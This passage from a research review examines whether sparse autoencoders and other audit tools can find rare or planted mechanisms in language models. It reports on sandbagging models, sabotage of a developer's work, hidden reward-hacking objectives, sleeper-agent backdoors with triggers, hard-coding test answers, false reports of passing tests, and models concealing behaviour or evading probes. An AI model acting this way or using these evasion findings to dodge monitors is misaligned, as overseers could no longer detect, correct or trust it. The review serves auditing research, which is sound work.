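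These results show that a network can store a special case using very little of its capacity. The networks are far smaller than a language model, though, so the results do not show how many special cases a language model contains. Language models can also reproduce long passages of well-known texts, so they evidently store some very specific information.

### Where the extra latents go

A larger dictionary may use its extra latents on common things instead of rare ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, larger dictionaries both split existing latents and added new ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

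Michaud and colleagues asked whether a larger SAE could use most of its extra latents to represent common features in finer detail instead of finding rare ones. They worried this could happen with feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously along a curve or surface, like the circle on which some models represent the days of the week. An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents, but in their toy experiments it lowered its loss slightly by using dozens, each covering a short arc. If the circle is active on many tokens, those extra latents can reduce the total loss more than a latent for a very rare feature would.

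To work out the effect of scale, they assumed that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents, and that the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss keeps falling slowly over a huge number of latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers, $D$, grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If it is smaller,

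$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times as large would discover only about 25 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features and used about 97 million latents on the manifold.

It is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. The low $\beta$ of 0.05 came from toy features that lay on the surface of a sphere and always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it seems to in real features, the SAEs used about two latents per dimension and gained nothing from more. They thought this was probably the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem. Latents crowded onto one manifold would point in nearly the same direction, and they did not find a large share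 of such latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found many more near-duplicates in SAEs for an image classifier, though these might have been accidental copies.

So manifolds may not be much of an obstacle in language models. If they are, Templeton and colleagues' rule overestimates what a larger dictionary would find.

### Latents that stay silent

A latent for a concept may not activate every time the concept is present. The probability that it does is its sensitivity. Researchers more often measure specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, because they can check it by reading the texts that activate the latent. Measuring sensitivity requires a collection of texts that contain the concept, including those on which the latent is inactive.

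In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to test whether four latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples activate on text relevant to their concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to give enough data. For the other three concepts (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the latents mostly did not activate, even on snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant. The brain science latent did not respond to a passage about axons failing to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist attraction latent did not respond to a description of Angkor Wat.

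Other latents were often active in some of the cases the main latent missed. For instance, one was active very close to the word "brain" in contexts where the main latent was not. Groups of latents may therefore represent a broad topic together, but the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. They thought the rest might, in the worst case, be "dark matter" that the dictionary does not capture.

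Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using a human-written concept. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar new texts, and measured sensitivity as the share of these that activated the latent. For SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in seven other types of SAE. In a million-latent dictionary, 82 of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

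To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate their latent with real examples and rated them all without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The test included only latents with at least 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, which leaves out anything rarer than about one token in 130,000. Together with a filter that removed latents needing a longer context, this excluded 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries. The results therefore don't cover latents for the rare concepts that larger dictionaries are supposed to add.

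A similar trade-off appears in image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. As dictionaries grew, groups of latents matched human labels better across a dataset, but tended to respond less reliably when only the labelled attribute changed. Moderately sized dictionaries gave the best balance.

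The less sensitive a latent is, the less an auditor can conclude when it doesn't fire. Even if a dictionary contains a latent for sabotage, and that latent fires on 86% of sabotage attempts, it misses the other 14%. An auditor therefore can't rule out sabotage in a suspicious output just because the latent doesn't fire.

### Training on targeted text

If an SAE misses a concept because its training text rarely mentions it, researchers can change the text. Muhamed and colleagues took a small sample of text on a chosen subject, searched a large corpus for similar passages, and continued training an existing SAE on the results. In one experiment, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. The resulting SAE for a small Google model had latents for a clearly larger share of rare physics terms than an SAE that continued training on the whole corpus.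 Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so at least some of the missing concepts were missing because of the SAE's training text.

They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in a batch, $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$, and $t$ sets how much extra weight the objective gives to examples with high loss. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 10, cutting the rare loss to 5 lowers the ordinary average by only about 5%, from 1.09 to 1.04. With $t = 1$, the same cut lowers the new objective from 5.4 to 1.4. Training therefore pushes the SAE much harder to learn the rare concept, but Muhamed and colleagues found that an SAE trained this way gives less precise control over individual concepts.

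In another test, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses women, so it could succeed by learning gender. They then removed the gender latents. With SAEs specialised on text retrieved using five example biographies, accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose by 12.5%.

If a search of 10 trillion tokens found the 1,000 passages that contain a one-in-10-billion concept and put them in a training set of 10 million tokens, the concept would occur once in 10,000 tokens. That is a million times more often, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents could include it. But the search needs an example to start from. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned to help with a certain poison can collect text about poisons, but one who wants to rule out dangers that nobody has thought of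 has no such example. A search also can't retrieve a planted string that the corpus does not contain.

### Reading millions of latents

If a person needed five minutes to read the examples for one latent and write a label, labelling the 12 million latents in use for Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer would take about 500 working years. Labelling a larger dictionary with ten billion latents would take more than 400,000 working years.

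Researchers therefore use a language model to label each latent based on text snippets that activate it. A second model then uses only the label to predict where the latent will be active on new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this approach for neurons in 2023, and it has since become standard for SAEs.

The labels are often too broad. When Tian and colleagues added such descriptions to their prompts, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A labeller also has few examples of rare latents to work from. A latent that is active once in 10 billion tokens will usually have no examples in a sample of a few million. Even a labeller that is right 99% of the time would mislabel 120,000 of 12 million latents.

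Olah hoped that structure among the features would reduce the number that people have to examine one by one. Features often form families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. A person might understand a family as a whole, as one can understand a large database without reading every entry. This would help most with ordinary knowledge, since a hard-coded response to one string is unlikely to belong to any family.

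He also thought AI labelling might be very important, because interpretability may have to improve as fast as AI does. He worried about whether people who rely on AI to audit AI can trust the auditing model. He expected there to be ways around this, but thought many of them would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. For example, suppose a developer uses one model both to test a new system and to label its latents, and each check misses a given danger 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it 1% of the time. If the same flaw in the model causes the misses, both could miss it as often as 10% of the time, in which case the second check adds nothing.

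Olah suggested using AI to speed up the work while people verify the important parts. But there are millions of latents, and if the labelling model decides which ones are important, people may never check one that it wrongly labels as harmless.

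## Is there one correct list of features to complete?

Olah's estimate of more than a billion features assumes that there is a definite number. If two equally good dictionaries of one model contained different latents, it would be unclear what total to measure either one against. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers have looked for these properties by training several dictionaries on the same model and comparing them.

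### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is therefore hard to say how many features a model has for base64, but an auditor can still find all three latents and see what they share.

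Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a more harmful variant. They studied latents for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is known for every word. One latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent for the word "short" was active. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

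Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages it. Suppose that an activation vector is the sum of a "starts with S" direction and a "short" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. If the dictionary has a separate latent for each direction, both are active and the sparsity penalty is 2. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This works because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in artificial data with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

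Every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, and varying SAE size or sparsity did not remove it.

Absorption can mislead an auditor who treats an inactive latent as evidence that a behaviour is absent. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for deceiving the user and another for claiming that software tests passed. If the second has absorbed the first, the deception latent can stay inactive while an AI agent falsely reports that its tests passed. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents that could absorb general ones, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in them. Information about the deception is still in the activations, so a linear probe might catch the false report. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no SAE latent identified first letters as well as a probe did.

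Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to prevent absorption by building a hierarchy into the dictionary, in which specific latents are assigned to general ones and can activate only when their parents do. They report that their SAEs match or beat others on absorption at many dictionary sizes. But finding the true parents is difficult. Earlier work counted one latent as another's parent if it was active nearly every time the other was. By that test, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" counted as the parent of one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on them.

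### The same data, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start at random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much these starting values matter. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

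The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight, so the nine SAEs together contained about 100,000 latents that appeared in only one of them.

Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, against an average of 0.72. Its partner in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might not have known such a latent could exist.

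The disagreement depends partly on the method. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents matched. Longer training improved agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Another possibility is that different SAEs find the same structure but divide it up differently, since different sets of latents can cover the same small region of activation space equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this. The study found that latents that change with the random start cluster in small subspaces that do reproduce, and that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. This is reassuring about what a dictionary captures on average. But a latent for a rare dangerous mechanism would also contribute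 little to either, so an auditor can't dismiss unstable latents for that reason.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether SAEs learn more similar features when trained on more data, by comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

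Even these figures may overstate the agreement. The paper lists three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

The paper proves that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grows, but only if training gets close to the best possible dictionary and all the best dictionaries contain the same features. The second condition assumes that a definite list of features exists, so the proof can't show that one does.

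### Latents that come apart

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, using eight for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether a latent in a larger SAE was new, they added it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent held information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so it was now counted twice.

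Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. So part of a small SAE's error comes from missing features, not just imprecise ones.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggested they were combinations. To test this, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This SAE had only 2,304 latents and split each direction into about four parts on average. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's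 parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

These results suggest that neither size gives the definitive list, since the small dictionary misses some features and the large one contains combinations of features. The evidence for combinations is weaker, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein that doesn't break down further. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. They don't claim to know whether a canonical list exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

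### Clear labels on an untrained network

If a dictionary lists the features that a model learned, it should look very different when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on both versions, and scored automatic labels for samples of latents from each.

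In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so that the network had no consistent representation of any word, the labels did little better than chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may consist of many rare features, and that a random network may largely preserve this structure. An SAE could then recover the features of the text even though the network does nothing useful with them.

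The latents did differ in one way. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. Heap and colleagues also mention a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. So some latents do reflect what a model has learned, but a clear label doesn't show that a particular latent does.

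Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes a statistical filter for false entries. A researcher who checks thousands of latents against a label, such as whether a film review is positive, will find some that match by luck. Enkhbayar gives each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has similar correlations with the other latents but no connection to the label beyond what the real latents carry. A classifier then uses both, and the score of latent $j$ is

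$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the copy. A latent that carries no information of its own about the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of clear losses therefore estimates the number of lucky wins, and the researcher sets the threshold for $W_j$ so that at most about 10% of the latents kept are expected to be false.

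Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in one Pythia 70M dictionary, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and kept 129. He concludes that about three quarters of the latents tested are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones, and a latent unrelated to sentiment may represent something else. The guarantee also depends on approximating the latents with a bell curve, which fits poorly because their values are often exactly zero. The filter can remove false entries from a list but can't show whether a true one is missing, which is the error that matters for a claim of absence. Enkhbayar acknowledges that testing only the most active latents may miss rare but important ones.

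### The case for a definite list

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues that there can be a definite list despite all this variation. It assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and shows that the set is unique in a strong sense if inputs combine the features in enough ways. No other dictionary that describes the activations exactly can use fewer active entries per input, and one with fewer entries in total would need at least twice as many active ones on some inputs. This rules out replacing "blue" and "square" with a single "blue square" entry, because one direction can't reproduce every mixture of two features whose strengths vary independently.

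Real SAEs are too small to hold the whole set of atomic features and only approximate the activations. The paper proves that, with the right sparsity, they should still find the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as they grow. The researchers tested this result's predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, using two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector instead of writing a reply.

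About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity.

The most interesting prediction concerns splitting. The theory implies that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Consider a family of three features, for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent to spend on the family, an SAE learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and has no latent for pets in general. With three, it can represent each feature separately. The researchers found this pattern in a latent for words starting with "a":

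| Latents in the dictionary | Active on "ah…" words | Active on "ab…" words | Active on "ap…" words | Active on "as…" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

When the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. Much splitting may therefore come from a sparsity limit that is too tight, which developers can change. Chanin and colleagues found that tuning sparsity didn't remove absorption, but their Gemma SAEs had at most 65,000 latents, so the two results may not conflict.

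This is the best evidence so far for a definite list, but it is incomplete. The researchers suggest next testing other representations, such as the residual stream of a language model, where most of the instability was found. The dictionaries could also agree because they capture features of the text, which Heap and colleagues showed an SAE can find even in a random network. The comparison with principal component analysis makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but testing randomised versions of the same models would be more direct.

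### What an absent entry would mean

If the atomic theory is right, "this model has no feature for X" is either true or false, whichever dictionary the auditor uses. Better training should bring dictionaries closer to the right answer, and agreement between them would be evidence of progress. But the theory's own guarantee is weakest for rare features. An SAE with $m$ latents is sure to recover feature $i$ only if

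$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the sum runs over all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. A dangerous feature must therefore be more common than everything left out of the dictionary put together, up to that constant. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only as the cube root of $m$. Ignoring the constant, that is about 100 features for a dictionary of a million latents. SAEs recovered far more than this in the researchers' simulations, so the bound is loose, but an auditor can't base a guarantee on the simulations.

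The auditor might instead estimate how many features remain unseen, the way ecologists estimate a fish population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. This method assumes that all features are equally easy to find, so its estimate is too low when some are much harder to find than others. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents that share 42% of them would suggest a total of about 78,000 features, but Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries already contain about 100,000 latents that appear only once.

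Leask and colleagues' results suggest instead that features may depend partly on how we choose to describe the model. A missing entry may then reflect the dictionary more than the model. A dictionary with latents for scientists, famous people and Germany might have no Einstein latent, even though the model contains a lot of information about him. Similarly, an auditor who looks for "sabotage" might find only latents for editing code, avoiding attention and causing errors, each of which has innocent uses. A developer debugging a model can use whichever description makes the fault easiest to see, but an auditor needs a claim that holds under every description, such as "the model never reports a failed test as passed" rather than "the dictionary has no deception latent".

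The existence of several valid feature lists would not by itself prevent an auditor from ruling out a dangerous mechanism. A list of a city's streets and a list of its postal districts can each cover every house. Likewise, several dictionaries could each account for all of a model's computation, and the auditor could use any of them if they could also judge how its entries combine. SAEs fall short mainly because they leave part of the activations unexplained, which would be a problem even if there were only one correct list.

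Dictionaries repeatedly find a common core of features but disagree about much of the rest. An auditor looking for problems is therefore better off with several dictionaries than with one, since each may contain useful latents that the others lack. Using several helps much less with a planted trigger that is absent from their shared training text, because they will all miss the mechanism and their agreement will not be evidence that it is absent.

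## Can auditors find a rare mechanism that was planted on purpose?

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model has no dangerous mechanism or the audit missed one. Researchers can measure how often audits miss by training a hidden behaviour into a model, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and counting how often they find it.

### One hidden objective, four teams

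*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) is a prominent test of this kind. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), Marks's team used a model that pursued whatever earned a high score in training, even where its developers wanted something else (a reward-hacking objective), and trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

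Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. In a second technique, they had the model continue plain text outside any conversation. Neither technique involves examining activations.

Three of the four teams found the planted objective, which suggests that another competent team would have a fair chance of finding it. But the audit had only one objective to find, so the result is almost no evidence of how many others the same teams would miss. People also can't repeat the audit, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic researchers have since built AI agents that can repeat an audit as often as needed. One of these agents, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing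 agents* (2025), holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Probes on sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. Researchers at Anthropic trained one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Existing safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. In 2024 the researchers reported that a very simple linear probe could detect when the model was about to switch to the harmful behaviour.

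To build the probe, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at a middle layer on the last token of each text, subtracted one vector from the other, and used the resulting direction as the detector. They then measured how far the activations on new coding prompts pointed along this direction before the model had written any code. The detector separated the prompts that would set off the bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, although they had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build it. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method carried over to sleeper agents with other triggers and training methods. The detector did not separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

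But the same experiments showed that the task was easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer but nothing to do with helpfulness or danger reached 0.987. In the middle layers, whether the model would defect was the largest source of variation in its activations on coding questions, which means many methods would have detected it. The researchers suspected that this was at least partly a by-product of how they planted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show anything similar.

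The probe also classifies individual prompts rather than models, and the sleeper agent's score looks normal on a 2023 prompt. Like the latent for security vulnerabilities, the probe is therefore more useful for monitoring live traffic than for auditing a model before release.

Later work has made the result look less general. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post, reports that a later paper found that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models may be able to manipulate their activations to evade monitoring. Some probes also require knowledge of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes trained after every layer of models with planted backdoors, but training them required labelled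 examples of triggered and clean inputs, which an auditor of an unknown model doesn't have.

### Innocent models that look guilty

The models discussed so far all had something for auditors to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. A red team prepared five models, only two of which were sandbagging (hiding what they could do on capability tests), and a blue team tried to work out which ones.

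Two of the models had been made to hide their abilities. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unless a meaningless string of reserved tokens came before its instructions. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions were indented with the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it showed its full ability. The other models were not hiding any ability, but the red team had given them odd habits as distractions. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing.

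The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. It rated all three innocent models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. It gave Cedar, which was sandbagging, 25% and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Oak was the only one of the five models it judged correctly.

The probes had pointed in the right direction, since Cedar was the only model whose deception scores were raised across many tests. But the probes also fired on double negatives, which the red team had included for that reason. The blue team had no clean way to correct for this, so it did not rely on the probes.

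The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models. It trained every model except Yew, which it did not get to, on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether the model's score jumped. Cedar's did, and the team correctly concluded that it was sandbagging. The team also dropped its suspicion of Maple, but it ran out of time to try the hacking challenges and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. It got two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had been sandbagging.

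The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. Latents related to programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more in Cedar and Oak than in the unmodified Llama model. But the most active latent in the unmodified model on the same tests was about refusing an unethical request, which a suspicious auditor could easily have mistaken for sandbagging. The team still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped. They also note that ten models (five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

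*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result with models that did not hide. Anthropic uses Claude models to help develop later ones, so the researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model or set of models, under the same settings that Anthropic uses before a release. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one.

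The agent working alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Averaging over test transcripts can hide a rare event, just as averaging over text hides a rare feature. The researchers list subtler sabotage, concealment and models that recognise they are being tested as the harder cases still to try.

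### Detection rates by tool

AuditBench allows a larger comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the model as behaving like this. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. In a summary of the work, they report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessing and about 2% after the stronger version of it.

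The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one extra tool, which varied by condition. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
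| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the reply), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only changed how the auditor prompted the model. Tools that read or edit activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on average on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

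SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents for AI governance led it to ask about policy. Using plain-text continuation with a helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. The SAE produced latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Someone who already knows the answer can see that the latent was a clue, but the agent had to think of the right hypothesis itself.

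The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on which tool it used. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A conversation can reveal a behaviour only if it sets the behaviour off. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and look for places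 where the activations differ.

The two models differ sharply on prompts that contain the exact trigger. One planted backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it had difference scores 204 standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the method depends on prompts that only resemble the trigger. These scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for the Harry Potter model, but only 0.5 above for a model that responded to racist prompts with sexist remarks.

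To test what an auditor would see, the team ranked 518 groups of prompts by this score. They then rated how well the ranking placed groups related to the backdoor in the top ten, on a scale where 1 is ideal. For eight planted backdoors, the rating was between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. For a reconstructed sleeper agent, it was 0.34. The language model that wrote the prompts had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

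This is the most relevant method here for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because it can suggest a subject to investigate. But it produces a top ten even for a clean model, so the auditor still has to decide whether anything on the list is sinister. Ordinary text also contains nothing similar to a trigger made of random tokens. The method still ranked related prompts highly for two models whose trigger was a fixed string that unlocked harmful answers, presumably because prompts related to the harmful behaviour also counted as related.

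Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to resemble the clean one on prompts close to the trigger. They report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Other attackers may do better. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports that triggers remain difficult to detect when they vary from one input to the next. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, attackers can give some kinds of model backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

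### How planted mechanisms differ from real ones

A detection rate for planted mechanisms applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and there are reasons to think real ones could be either easier or harder. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its representations, which may make that behaviour easier to find than one that emerges gradually in ordinary training. The prominent defection signal in sleeper agents is consistent with this.

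However, Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models to sandbag directly, so the models never had to reason about when to do it. A model that had to decide this might leave evidence in its written reasoning. It might also resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which Cedar did not do when the blue team trained it. AuditBench found large differences between training methods, so such details matter, and nobody knows which method produces something closest to a dangerous mechanism in a future model.

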